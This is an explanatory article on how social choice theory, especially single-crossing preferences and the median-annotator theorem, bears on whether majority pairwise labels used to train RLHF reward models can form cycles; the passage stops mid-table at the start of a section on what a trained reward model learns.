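# Single-crossing annotator preferences: when majority labels form a ranking, and how many comparisons reveal it

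## Why can majority votes over pairwise labels contradict each other?

A reward model assigns each response from a language model a number, its reward, that predicts how much people will like it. Developers train reward models on comparisons in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. People often disagree. If a developer settles each disagreement by majority vote, the results can form a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, and no set of rewards can reproduce that. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, has dealt with the same problem in elections for more than two centuries. One of its answers is a condition called single-crossing. Roughly, if an odd number of voters can be lined up so that, for each pair of options, the preferred option changes at most once along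 the line, their majority votes never form a cycle.

### From labels to rewards

Training a reward model is one stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of fitting a language model to what people want. Annotators compare responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards responses with high predicted reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons are popular because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", and another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator prefers the second response,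 and the label records only that preference, not how much better the response was.

To get from such labels to numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. If r(y) is the reward of response y, the chance that an annotator prefers y to y′ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}.$$

Suppose y has reward 2 and y′ has reward 1. The formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73, so about 73 labels in 100 should favour y. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same result. Training fits the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. If two-thirds of annotators prefer y to y′, and there is nothing else to fit, the best difference is ln 2, or about 0.69.

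Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that the method assumes annotators are interchangeable and their disagreements are noisy readings of one shared truth. That seems fine for the question about the South African president. But on euthanasia, or how blunt a piece of criticism should be, two annotators may both understand the task and still want different answers. Fitting a single reward then aggregates their preferences, whether or not anyone intended it to. The problem is clearest when labels are reduced to majority votes. Halpern and colleagues add that many prominent projects do this for each pair before they fit anything, and discard the size of the majority as noise.

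### Annotators as voters

Suppose n annotators compare m responses to the same prompt. In the social choice literature, the annotators would be called voters and the responses candidates. A comparison is one question to one annotator about one pair of responses, and the number of comparisons is the natural measure of labeling effort. Assume for now that every annotator has a strict ranking of all m responses, with no ties, and answers every comparison from it. The list of all n rankings is the profile. The majority relation gives, for each pair, the response that more than half of the annotators prefer, which always exists when n is odd. If the majority relation has no ties and no cycles, it orders all the responses, and that order is the majority ranking.

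Real labelling projects almost never have a complete profile. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares RLHF with a textbook election, in which a fixed set of voters ranks a fixed list of candidates. In RLHF, each annotator sees a small part of an endless supply of responses, there is no guarantee about who labels what, and the reward model must also score responses that no annotator saw. The complete profile is still the right place to start, because if the majorities contradict each other even when everyone has ranked everything, collecting more labels will not help.

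### Three annotators and a circle

Suppose three annotators each rank three responses from best to worst. Annotator 1 ranks them a, b, c; annotator 2 ranks them b, c, a; and annotator 3 ranks them c, a, b. The annotators then vote on each pair.

| Pair | Annotator 1 (a, b, c) | Annotator 2 (b, c, a) | Annotator 3 (c, a, b) | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | a | b | a | a, by 2 to 1 |
| b or c | b | b | c | b, by 2 to 1 |
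| c or a | a | c | c | c, by 2 to 1 |

This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in 1785. A reward that matched all three votes would need r(a) > r(b), r(b) > r(c) and r(c) > r(a). The first two inequalities imply r(a) > r(c), which contradicts the third, so no such reward exists. The argument does not depend on Bradley-Terry, so using a different formula to link rewards to choices would not remove the contradiction.

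Each vote splits two to one, so a model trained with the formula would match the votes only if r(a) − r(b), r(b) − r(c) and r(c) − r(a) were each ln 2. These differences always add up to zero, whereas three times ln 2 is about 2.08, so no rewards can match all three votes. The best fit to the nine labels gives all three responses the same reward. The trained model then predicts a probability of 50% for each response in every pair, even though two of the three annotators agree on every pair.

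Each annotator's ranking is consistent, but the majority labels contradict each other because each vote has a different majority behind it. Annotators 1 and 3 prefer a to b, and annotators 1 and 2 prefer b to c. Only annotator 1 holds both preferences, so only annotator 1 has to prefer a to c to be consistent. The other two prefer c to a, so c wins that vote.

The same reasoning limits how lopsided the votes in a cycle can be. An annotator can agree with at most two of the three judgments "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a", since agreeing with all three would make that annotator's own ranking circular. The three winning shares therefore add up to at most 2, and the smallest is at most two-thirds. With five annotators, at least two of the three votes in such a cycle must be 3 to 2.

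The example turns up all over the recent literature in different clothes. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) has it as three tables of +1s and −1s, one per rater, which average out to a table with a margin of one-third in each direction of the circle. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, build it from scoring functions, which is perhaps the more telling version for reward modelling. Their three people each have what amounts to a private reward model:

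| Response | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| y₂ | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| y₃ | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Two people out of three score y₁ above y₂, two score y₂ above y₃, and two score y₃ above y₁. No reward can represent these majority preferences, even though each person's scores are a reward for their own. Averaging the scores doesn't recover the majority's view either, because every response averages 5. Munos and colleagues use this example to argue for training on a model of pairwise preferences instead of a reward.

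### When a reward exists

If no pair is tied, a reward that matches every majority verdict exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, which the Annals of Statistics has accepted. To match the verdicts, the reward only has to be higher for y than for y′, by any amount, whenever a majority prefers y to y′.

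The argument about a, b and c above proves one direction. For the other, we draw an arrow from each response to every response it beats. If there are no ties, we can always arrange the responses in a row so that each beats the next. If a later response beat an earlier one, following the row from the earlier response to the later one and then taking the arrow back would form a cycle. So if there are no cycles, every response beats everything after it, and we can assign the rewards m, m − 1, ..., 1 along the row. This proves that a suitable reward exists, but doesn't show whether ordinary training on the labels finds one.

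Liu and colleagues also show that it is enough to look for cycles of length three. Suppose the shortest cycle in the diagram has four or more responses, starting with y₁ beating y₂ and ending with some response z beating y₁. If z beats y₂, skipping y₁ gives a shorter cycle, which is impossible. If y₂ beats z, then y₁, y₂ and z form a cycle of three, again shorter than the original.

### How often cycles should appear

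How often majority votes form a cycle depends heavily on how we assume people's rankings arise. Three responses can be ranked in six ways. Liu and colleagues randomly drew the share of people holding each ranking and found that about 6% of these draws produce a cycle. If just three annotators each pick one of the six rankings at random, a cycle occurs only when the second and third annotators hold the two other rotations of the first annotator's ranking. This happens in 2 out of 36 cases, or 1 in 18.

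More responses mean more chances for a cycle. If three annotators rank 30 responses at random and we split the responses into ten separate groups of three, each group independently has a 17 in 18 chance of having no cycle. All ten groups are free of cycles with probability (17/18)¹⁰, or about 0.56, so a cycle exists with probability at least about 0.44. This is a lower bound because it uses only ten of the 4,060 possible triples. With 120 responses, the same bound is above 0.89.

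Random rankings are a silly picture of human taste, of course, since some responses are simply better. Liu and colleagues therefore extend the result to the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight. An annotator fills first place by a lottery in which each response's chance is proportional to its weight, then fills second place by the same lottery among the rest, and so on down. There must be at least three annotators, who draw their rankings independently and from the same weights, and the weights must stay between two fixed positive bounds however many responses there are. Under those assumptions the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as responses multiply. (Anyone checking the paper should know that its letters are swapped relative to the ones here: it has m labelers and n responses.)

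For someone with eight responses per prompt, this is less of a concern than the limit suggests. How quickly the probability approaches the limit depends on the number of annotators and on how unequal the weights are, and the constants in the proof are very small. With three annotators and a heaviest weight ten times the lightest, the proof's bound doesn't reach one-half until there are roughly 450 million responses. The true probability must rise much faster than this bound, because a large batch always contains many triples with nearly equal weights. Still, the theorem is about very large batches, and Liu and colleagues note that labelers in practice rank only a few responses.

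In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), panels of five professional designers compared four AI-generated images per prompt on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts per criterion. No single designer's choices contained a circular triple, but the panels' majorities contained a cycle on 6.2% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion. Five random rankings of four images would produce a cycle 21.1% of the time. The study used images, not text, and 80 prompts is a small sample for estimating such a rate, but panels drawn from existing data on sushi, films and photo-style images gave similar figures (10.7%, 14.6% and 6.0%). Cycles in small panels are therefore uncommon but not rare. Close votes were also common, with nearly half of all pairs splitting 3 to 2.

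Zhu and colleagues seem too quick to read the low cycle rates as evidence against factions among the designers and for a weak shared ordering with individual noise. Suppose three of five annotators hold one ranking and the other two hold its exact reverse. Every pair splits 3 to 2, the closest split possible with five votes, but there is never a cycle because the larger camp wins every vote and its ranking becomes the majority ranking. Three camps with the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b can produce a cycle even with wider margins.

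Whether majority votes form a cycle depends on which rankings occur together in a group, so knowing how much the annotators disagree isn't enough to tell. The Luce model gives every possible ranking some probability, so a combination that produces a cycle will eventually occur. If a group's disagreements follow a pattern, that combination might never occur. Such a pattern could also save money. Asking all five designers about all six pairs takes 30 comparisons per prompt, and the count grows with the number of annotators times roughly the square of the number of responses. If the pattern lets one person's answers predict another's, many of those comparisons are redundant. Which patterns of disagreement rule out cycles, and how many labels do they save?

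## What does it mean for annotators' preferences to be single-crossing?

One such pattern is single-crossing, in which people differ along a single line, as voters might from left to right. A profile is single-crossing if we can number the annotators 1 to n so that, for every pair of responses x and y, there is a k from 0 to n such that annotators 1 to k all prefer one of the two and annotators k + 1 to n all prefer the other. (If k is 0 or n, everyone agrees.) Such a numbering is called an annotator order, and the gap between annotators k and k + 1 is the pair's crossing point. Different pairs can have different crossing points, but the same annotator order must work for every pair.

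Take five annotators, A1 to A5, who rank three responses as follows.

| Pair | A1 (abc) | A2 (bac) | A3 (bca) | A4 (bca) | A5 (cba) | Crossing point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | a | b | b | b | b | between A1 and A2 |
| a or c | a | a | c | c | c | between A2 and A3 |
| b or c | b | b | b | b | c | between A4 and A5 |

Each row changes once, so the profile is single-crossing. If A1 and A2 swapped places, the row for a and b would read b, a, b, b, b, which changes twice, but the profile would still be single-crossing because only one line-up has to work. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, suggest showing the condition visually by writing the rankings side by side as columns and tracing each response's path from column to column. In a single-crossing profile, any two paths cross at most once when the columns follow a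 line-up that works.

An equivalent condition, often easier to use, is that whenever two annotators agree about a pair, everyone standing between them agrees too. No order of the three annotators from the Condorcet cycle, with rankings abc, bca and cab, satisfies this condition. Annotator 2 is alone in preferring b to a, so annotator 2 can't stand between the other two. Annotator 3 is alone in preferring c to b, and annotator 1 is alone in preferring a to c, so neither of them can stand in the middle, but one of the three must.

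Single-crossing annotators can still disagree violently. Even the two camps with exactly opposite rankings qualify, because every pair switches at the border between them.

### One trait behind the rankings

Why would anyone's preferences line up like this? The simplest reason is that people have different amounts of one trait, and the trait drives their disagreements. Suppose someone with trait value t gets utility

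$$u(x, t) = f(x) + t\,g(x)$$

from response x. Here f(x) is how much a person with t = 0 likes x, and g(x) is how quickly that liking grows with t. Comparing x with y means looking at the difference

$$u(x, t) - u(y, t) = [f(x) - f(y)] + t\,[g(x) - g(y)].$$

As t varies, this difference follows a straight line. If the line slopes, it passes through zero exactly once, at

$$t^* = \frac{f(x) - f(y)}{g(y) - g(x)}.$$

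Everyone below t\* prefers one response and everyone above it prefers the other. If g(x) = g(y), the trait doesn't affect the comparison, so everyone has the same preference. Sorting people by t therefore gives an annotator order, as long as nobody is exactly indifferent.

Income tax is the textbook example. Suppose a country is choosing between a 20% tax that funds a payment of 5,000 to every citizen and a 40% tax that funds a payment of 9,000. Someone who earns y has 0.8y + 5,000 under the lower tax and 0.6y + 9,000 under the higher one. These are equal at y = 20,000, so people who earn less than that prefer the 40% tax and people who earn more prefer the 20% tax. Income is the trait, the payment is f, and the share of income that people keep is g. A third tax rate would add two more break-even incomes, but people would still be ordered by income.

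This calculation ignores how taxes change the amount people work. Roberts (1977), in *Voting over income tax schedules*, studied voters who adjust their hours, and Saporiti and Tohmé, in *Single-Crossing, Strategic Voting and the Median Choice Rule*, set out a simplified version of the model. A number θ measures how far each person's effective working time falls short, so a higher θ means a lower income. Once everyone has chosen their hours, θ affects the comparison of tax rates only through the term −(1 − τ)θ, where τ is the tax rate. This is the same formula as before, with θ as the trait and −(1 − τ) as g. Moving from a lower rate τ″ to a higher rate τ′ changes a person's utility by (τ′ − τ″)θ plus an amount that is the same for everybody, so people with less earning power always gain more, or lose less, from the higher rate.

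For annotators, the trait might be tolerance for risk in answers. Suppose a tenant asks whether to stop paying rent until the landlord repairs the heating. Response a tells the tenant to see a lawyer, b explains the usual rules and warns that they vary, and c drafts a letter announcing that the rent will stop. Let f be 4, 3 and 0 for a, b and c, and let g be 0, 1 and 2, since c is the boldest. Five annotators with different risk tolerances then produce exactly the rankings of A1 to A5.

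| Annotator | t | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 1 | abc |
| A2 | 1.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 3 | bac |
| A3 | 2.2 | 4 | 5.2 | 4.4 | bca |
| A4 | 2.8 | 4 | 5.8 | 5.6 | bca |
| A5 | 3.5 | 4 | 6.5 | 7 | cba |

The preference between a and b switches at t = 1, between a and c at t = 2, and between b and c at t = 3. A3 and A4 differ in risk tolerance, but no switch falls between 2.2 and 2.8, so they have the same ranking and their comparisons can't be used to distinguish them.

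The straight-line formula is stricter than the definition, which lets each utility difference follow a curve as long as it changes sign at most once. But Kartik, Lee and Rappoport (2022), in *Single-Crossing Differences in Convex Environments*, show that single-crossing requires something close to the formula when people also choose between gambles. In one of their examples, three outcomes are worth 0, t² + ½ and 2 to a person whose trait t lies between −1 and 1. Everyone ranks these outcomes the same way, so no pair ever switches. But a coin flip between the worst and best outcomes is worth 1 on average, and the middle outcome beats it only if t² is above ½. People at both ends of the line therefore prefer the middle outcome and people in the centre prefer to gamble, so the preference switches twice. If the line has two ends, ruling this out for every possible gamble requires each person's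 utility to amount to a weighted average of the utilities at those ends, with the weight shifting steadily towards one end. Annotators who only compare a fixed set of responses can satisfy single-crossing under much weaker conditions.

### From tax schedules to a general condition

The idea developed mostly in work on taxation. Clearwater, Puppe and Slinko (2015), in *Generalizing the Single-Crossing Property on Lines and Trees to Intermediate Preferences*, credit the property to James Mirrlees, whose 1971 work on income tax dealt with people who differ in earning ability. For voting on taxes, economists already had one condition that prevents majority cycles, single-peakedness, under which each voter has a favourite tax rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it. But once voters adjust their working hours, their preferences over tax rates needn't be single-peaked. According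 to Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2006), in *Fairness and Direct Democracy*, Thomas Romer worked out in 1975 when they are, and Roberts then weakened the requirement to a condition called hierarchical adherence.

Other versions followed under other names. In *Intermediate Preferences and the Majority Rule*, Grandmont (1978) used "intermediate" preferences, where a person between two others shares any preference those two have in common. Paul Rothstein introduced "order restriction" in 1990. It requires that people can be ordered so that, for every pair of options, everyone who prefers one option is on one side of everyone who prefers the other, with anyone indifferent in between. For strict rankings, this is the definition given above. In *Representative Voter Theorems*, Rothstein (1991) studied when a single voter's preferences can stand in for the majority's, the property that makes the condition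 useful for majority labels.

Gans and Smart (1996), in *Majority voting with single-crossing preferences*, showed that several of these earlier conditions either imply or are equivalent to one ordinal single-crossing condition, and used it to analyse votes on redistributive taxes and bargaining by trade unions. Some of the earlier conditions concern marginal rates of substitution, meaning how much of one good a person would give up for a little more of another. The ordinal condition depends only on which option each person prefers, which is all a comparison label records.

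Many economic versions also order the options, such as from low tax to high, and require people further along the line to lean towards higher options. With strict rankings this adds nothing, because the order of the people already yields an order of the options, as Saporiti (2009) points out in *Strategy-proofness and single-crossing*. One such order is the leftmost annotator's ranking of the responses. If someone further right disagrees with the leftmost annotator about a pair, the preference has switched towards the response that comes later in that ranking, and it can't switch back.

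### Few rankings and one line-up

A single-crossing profile over m responses contains at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 distinct rankings, no matter how many annotators there are. Whenever the ranking changes from one annotator to the next in the order, at least one pair of responses switches. Each pair switches at most once, and there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the ranking changes at most m(m − 1)/2 times. Including the first annotator's ranking gives the bound.

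With three responses the limit is four, and the running example reaches it with abc, bac, bca and cba. Elkind and colleagues show that the limit can be reached for any number of responses. One way is to take any ranking and move its top response down one place at a time until it is last. The next response then moves down until it is just above that one, and so on until the ranking is reversed. Each step swaps a pair that has not been swapped before. For eight responses, this gives 29 of the 40,320 possible rankings.

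Single-crossing limits which rankings can occur together in a group of annotators, but it doesn't rule out any individual ranking. Saporiti gives two sets of rankings of three options, each as large as single-crossing permits. With the options renamed, one set is abc, acb, cab and cba, and the other is abc, bac, bca and cba. Together they include all six possible rankings.

The rankings also pin down the line-up almost completely. If no two annotators have the same ranking, the annotator order is unique up to reversal. Elkind and colleagues prove this by induction on the number of annotators, but counting disagreements gets there too. Let d(i, j) be the number of pairs that annotators i and j rank differently. If j stands between i and k, then j agrees with both of them wherever they agree with each other. On every other pair i and k are opposed, so j sides with exactly one of them. It follows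 that

$$d(i, k) = d(i, j) + d(j, k).$$

Since the rankings are all different, both terms on the right are positive, and d(i, k) is larger than either. So in any group of three annotators, the two who disagree most have the third between them. The rankings alone therefore determine who is between whom, which fixes the order of the whole line except for which end we call the left.

This also gives a way to rebuild the line-up from complete rankings, by finding the two annotators who disagree most, putting one of them at the left end, and sorting everyone else by the number of pairs on which they disagree with that person. In the running example, A1 and A5 disagree most, on all three pairs. With A1 at the left end, A2 comes next because it disagrees with A1 on one pair, followed by A3 and A4 with two each, and then A5. A3 and A4 have identical rankings, so they can trade places, but moving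 anyone else breaks the order unless the whole line is reversed.

### Ordering the responses instead of the people

Single-crossing is easily confused with single-peakedness, which Duncan Black introduced in 1948 and which also rules out majority cycles when the number of voters is odd. Under single-peakedness, the responses lie on a line. Each annotator has a favourite and prefers the nearer of any two responses on the same side of it. Elkind and colleagues give the example of housemates choosing a thermostat setting, where someone whose ideal is 20 degrees should like 22 better than 25.

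Preferences can be both single-peaked and single-crossing. Suppose annotators and responses all have positions on one line, and an annotator at t values a response at x at −(x − t)². These preferences are single-peaked because nearer responses are always better. Expanding the square gives −x² + 2tx − t², and the last term is the same for every response, so it can't affect any comparison. Dropping it leaves f(x) + t g(x), with f(x) = −x² and g(x) = 2x, so the preferences are also single-crossing. The running example satisfies both conditions, with the responses in the order a, b, c. Elkind and colleagues note that a single-crossing profile is always single-peaked if every response is somebody's favourite.

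Without that extra assumption, preferences can be single-crossing but not single-peaked. Consider three annotators with rankings abc, acb and cba, an example from Saporiti with the letters changed. With the annotators in that order, the preference between each pair of responses switches exactly once, so the profile is single-crossing. It is not single-peaked, because single-peakedness allows only the two responses at the ends of the line to be ranked last, and here each of the three responses is ranked last by someone.

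Which assumption is easier to believe depends on what is being compared. Saporiti and Tohmé argue that it is often more natural to order people by something like income or ideology than to order the alternatives. That seems right for many prompts, where one answer may be longer, another friendlier and a third more accurate, with no obvious way to order them. Single-crossing doesn't require an order on the answers, but it is still a demanding assumption, because a single ordering of the annotators has to account for their disagreements about every pair of answers.

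### What goes wrong with two traits

Suppose responses a and b are both correct, but a is blunt and b is gentle. Responses c and d contain the same mistake, but c is short and d is long. Four annotators all rank the correct responses first, but they differ in whether they like bluntness and whether they like brevity, and each has a different combination of these tastes.

| Annotator | Tone | Length | Ranking |
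|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | blunt | short | abcd |
| B2 | blunt | long | abdc |
| B3 | gentle | short | bacd |
| B4 | gentle | long | badc |

These rankings are single-peaked with the responses in the order c, b, a, d, but they are not single-crossing. The choice between a and b splits the annotators two against two, so the crossing point would have to be in the middle of the line of annotators, with B1 and B2 in the same half. The choice between c and d also splits them two against two, which would put B1 and B3 in the same half. Each half holds only two annotators, so B1 can't be in the same half as both B2 and B3.

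The problem arises only when all four combinations are present. Without B2, for example, the other three can be put in single-crossing order as B1, B3, B4. So a second trait causes no problem here if it tracks the first closely enough that one combination never occurs. If the traits vary independently, a large group will eventually contain all four. Reward models that describe each person by weights on several features allow this.

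Elkind and colleagues report a 2013 theorem by Robert Bredereck and co-authors. By this theorem, a profile fails to be single-crossing only if it contains at least one of two patterns. In the first, four annotators split two pairs in all four possible ways, as B1 to B4 do. In the second, three annotators are each the odd one out on some pair, as in the Condorcet cycle.

Majority preferences can be free of cycles even when annotators' preferences aren't single-crossing. B1 to B4 can be placed at the corners of a square so that neighbours differ in one taste, and their preferences are single-crossing along any shortest path between corners. Clearwater and colleagues prove that profiles with this property on a square grid or a branching tree never produce majority cycles. However, a cycle can occur when preferences depend on two traits. Elkind and colleagues place three people and three options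 on a plane so that, when each person ranks the options from nearest to farthest, the rankings are abc, bca and cab.

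## What does single-crossing guarantee about majority votes?

If an odd number of annotators have single-crossing preferences, their majority votes never form a cycle, and the majority ranking is the ranking of the median annotator, the one in the middle of the annotator order. Saporiti traces the result to Roberts and Grandmont. Rothstein called it the representative voter theorem.

### Why the middle annotator always wins

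Let n = 2k − 1, so annotator k is in the middle with k − 1 annotators on each side. Suppose annotator k prefers x to y. The preference over this pair switches at most once along the line, so it can't switch on both sides of annotator k. On at least one side, all k − 1 annotators agree with annotator k, so x gets at least k of the 2k − 1 votes, which is a majority. The same argument works for any pair, so the majority agrees with annotator k on every pair.

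In the running example, the middle annotator is A3, whose ranking is bca. The majority votes give the same ranking, since b beats both a and c by 4 to 1, and c beats a by 3 to 2. All three results are consistent with rewards of 3 for b, 2 for c and 1 for a.

The crossing points also determine the margins. If a pair switches between annotators j and j + 1, the vote splits j to n − j, so the vote is close when the pair switches near the middle. Here the close vote is between a and c, which switch right next to A3. If two more people with A1's ranking join the group, the middle of the line moves from A3 to A2, whose ranking is bac, and only the verdict between a and c changes.

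### Ties in even groups

With an even number of annotators, two are in the middle. If they agree about a pair, everyone on at least one side of them agrees too, so their preferred response wins a majority. If they disagree, the preference switches between them and the vote is a tie. So one response beats another only when both middle annotators prefer it. Majority wins can't form a cycle, because if both middle annotators prefer x to y and y to z, both also prefer x to z.

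A tie can't always be taken to mean that two responses are equally good. Elkind and colleagues give an example in which two annotators have the ranking bac and two have the ranking cba. All four prefer b to a, but c ties with both. If tied responses were equally good, a and b would each be as good as c, and therefore as good as each other, which contradicts all four annotators. A reward therefore can't both put b above a and give tied responses equal rewards.

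If a project breaks such ties by tossing a separate coin for each tied pair, there is a one in four chance that a beats c and c beats b, which together with the unanimous vote for b over a makes a cycle. Breaking ties by a fixed order of a, then c, then b would produce the same cycle every time. It is safer to let one of the four annotators decide every tie. This has the same effect as adding a copy of that annotator to the group. The copy can stand next to the original without making any pair switch twice, so cloning voters never destroys the single-crossing property (*Drawing a Map of Elections*, 2025). The group then has an odd number of members, so the theorem applies.

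### Majority rankings without single-crossing

Single-peaked preferences also give an odd group a majority ranking, but possibly one that nobody holds. Elkind and colleagues show this with three annotators:

| Annotator | Ranking |
|---|---|
| C1 | abcd |
| C2 | bcda |
| C3 | cbad |

These preferences are single-peaked with the responses in the order a, b, c, d. The favourites are a, b and c, and the middle one, b, wins every vote. Without b, the favourites are a, c and c, so c comes second. Of the remaining two, C1 and C3 prefer a to d, so a comes third. The majority ranking is bcad, which matches none of the three individual rankings. C2's ranking differs from it only in placing d above a.

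Single-crossing therefore guarantees more than the absence of cycles, since someone in any odd group must hold the majority ranking. It is nearly the only condition that guarantees this. *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single-Crossing Property* (Puppe and Slinko, 2015) proves that if every odd group drawn from a set of rankings includes someone who holds the majority ranking, the set is either single-crossing or a special set of four rankings. The rankings of B1 to B4, who differed in their tastes for bluntness and brevity, are an example of such a set of four. The votes on a against b and on c against d are separate, and every combination of outcomes matches one of the four rankings. Someone must therefore hold the majority ranking if all four are present, and if one is missing, the others are single-crossing, so the same guarantee applies.

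The drawback of this guarantee is that few different rankings can occur together. The table compares the largest number of rankings that each condition permits with the size of the largest possible set of rankings that never produces a majority cycle when the number of annotators is odd.

| Condition on the set | 4 responses | 8 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Single-crossing | 7 | 29 |
| Single-peaked | 8 | 128 |
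| No cycles in any odd group | 9 | 224 |

A drawback of the bottom row is that some response may never come first. In *The Single-Peaked Domain Revisited*, Puppe (2016) proved that a set with no cycles must be single-peaked if every response comes first in some ranking and the set contains a path of neighbouring swaps from one ranking to its exact reverse. One of the sets of nine rankings contains such a path, and c never comes first in it.

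*Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues, 2026) measures narrowness another way, as the average share of pairs on which a random ranking disagrees with the closest ranking in the set. As the number of responses grows, this average approaches one-half for single-crossing sets, the same as for a set containing just one ranking. Annotators don't rank at random, so this doesn't predict how badly the condition fits them, but with many responses the condition does require their disagreements to be very orderly.

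Puppe and Slinko credit Amartya Sen with an exact test for whether a set of rankings can ever produce a cycle. A cycle is impossible if and only if, for any three responses, at least one never comes first, never comes second or never comes last among the three. In the running example, b is never last. The Condorcet cycle fails the test because each response takes each place once.

Failing the test means only that some group with those rankings would produce a cycle. A particular group may still have none. If three of five annotators have the ranking abc and the other two have bca and cab, the majority agrees with abc on every pair. Preferences can also be single-crossing only within separate groups. *Majority voting and the single-crossing property when voters belong to separate groups* (2013) gives conditions under which the combined majorities still have no cycles. Some further condition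 is necessary because three groups of one person each could have the rankings abc, bca and cab, which together produce a cycle.

A cycle, however, does show that annotators' preferences aren't single-crossing, if an odd number of annotators all judged every pair and each was consistent. The designers studied by Zhu and colleagues met those conditions, so their preferences weren't single-crossing on any prompt where their majorities formed a cycle.

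### Different people for different pairs

The theorem assumes that the same people judge every pair, which RLHF projects usually don't guarantee. This is probably its most important limitation for labelling.

Suppose a project collects one label per pair from the annotators in the running example and sends each pair to a different person.

| Pair | Annotator | Ranking | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | A1 | abc | a |
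| b or c | A3 | bca | b |
| a or c | A5 | cba | c |

The labels put a over b, b over c and c over a, which is a Condorcet cycle, even though everyone answered honestly and the group's preferences are single-crossing. Each label reflects the median of the people who judged that pair, in this case a single person. The three labels come from three different rankings, so they need not be consistent with each other.

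This assignment is no freak. If the project picks one of the five annotators at random for each pair, the labels form a cycle with probability

$$\frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{4}{5}\cdot\frac{3}{5} + \frac{4}{5}\cdot\frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{2}{5} = 0.16.$$

The first term is the chance of the cycle above, and the second is the chance of the same cycle in reverse. Larger panels make cycles less common, but the rate falls slowly. Suppose the rankings A1 to A5 are equally common in a large pool of people. If three new people vote on each pair, a cycle appears about 9% of the time, and with five new people, about 5%. The rate falls because larger panels are more likely to agree with the pool's majority, but they must be very large to do so reliably on pairs that split the pool almost evenly.

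A fixed panel, in which the same annotators judge every pair, avoids the problem at any odd size. Removing annotators from the line can't make preferences on a pair switch more often along it, so a panel drawn from a single-crossing group is itself single-crossing and has its own median annotator. The panel can change from one prompt to the next, because majority votes never compare responses to different prompts.

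A fixed panel's ranking may differ from the whole group's. There are ten ways to choose three of the five annotators in the running example. In seven of them, the median is A3 or A4 and the panel's ranking is bca, the same as the group's. In the other three, the median is A2 and the panel puts a above c. In the extreme case, a panel of one never contradicts itself but may be far from the middle. If the project knew who the median annotator was, that person's answers alone would give the group's ranking. Even then, consistent labels don't guarantee that a reward model trained on them will learn the ranking behind them.

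### When annotators don't answer honestly

Everything so far assumes that annotators report their true preferences. Take a fixed panel of A1, A3 and A5, whose true rankings are abc, bca and cba. If all three answer honestly, the majority ranking is bca. A5 would like c to win but can't make c beat b, because A1 and A3 both prefer b. But if A5 falsely labels a as better than b, the majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, so that one label turns the ranking into a cycle. A consistency check wouldn't catch it, because A5's three answers still form a valid ranking, cab.

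Elkind and colleagues prove that A5 can't do better than this by lying. If one response beats all the others, no annotator can get an outright winner they like more by lying. Anyone who prefers y to the winner x already votes for y, and x has a majority without them. A lie can at most create a cycle that leaves the group without a winner, which helps the liar if the project then settles the cycle in their favour.

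Asking annotators only for their favourites is one way to remove the temptation to misreport. The winner is the middle reported favourite when the responses are ordered a, b, c, as in the ranking at the left end of the line. The panel's favourites are a, b and c, so b wins. If A5 claims to like b best, b still wins. If A5 claims to like a best, the winner is a, which A5 likes least.

Saporiti worked out which other rules have this property. His "peak rules" add n − 1 fixed ballots to the n reported favourites and choose the median. Placing half of the fixed ballots at each end gives the ordinary median for an odd group, and other placements tilt the result to one side. Each fixed ballot has to name a response that some allowed ranking puts first. To see why, suppose three annotators have the rankings abc, acb and cba, nobody may rank b first, and the fixed ballots are b and c. The list is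 a, a, b, c, c, so b wins. The second annotator, who likes b least, can make c win by reporting it as the favourite.

Saporiti proved that the peak rules are the only ones that treat all annotators alike, choose a response whenever it is everyone's favourite, and never reward a lie. The result assumes that the allowed rankings form a single-crossing set that can't be enlarged, that everybody knows the set, and that nobody may report a ranking outside it. These restrictions would rule out A5's false ranking, cab, which doesn't fit with the other rankings in the running example. Saporiti concedes that the ban on other rankings is unrealistic, and a second theorem drops it. Even if annotators may report any strict ranking, the peak rules never reward a lie as long as everyone's true preferences are single-crossing.

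These rules choose a single response, but a reward model has to score all of them. The rules also require knowing the order of the responses in advance. Pairwise majority voting doesn't require that order and produces a full ranking when people are honest, but A5 can create a cycle by voting dishonestly.

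## Does a reward model trained on these labels learn the majority ranking?

A reward model trained on these labels may not learn the majority ranking, even if a fixed panel judges every pair honestly. Suppose three annotators rank three responses abc and two rank them bca. If we list the three annotators before the two, the preference on each pair switches at most once along the list, so the profile is single-crossing. The majority ranking is abc, but a reward model trained on all 15 labels puts b first. The table shows how often each response wins.

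| Response | Wins against a | Wins against b | Wins against c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| b | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| c | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

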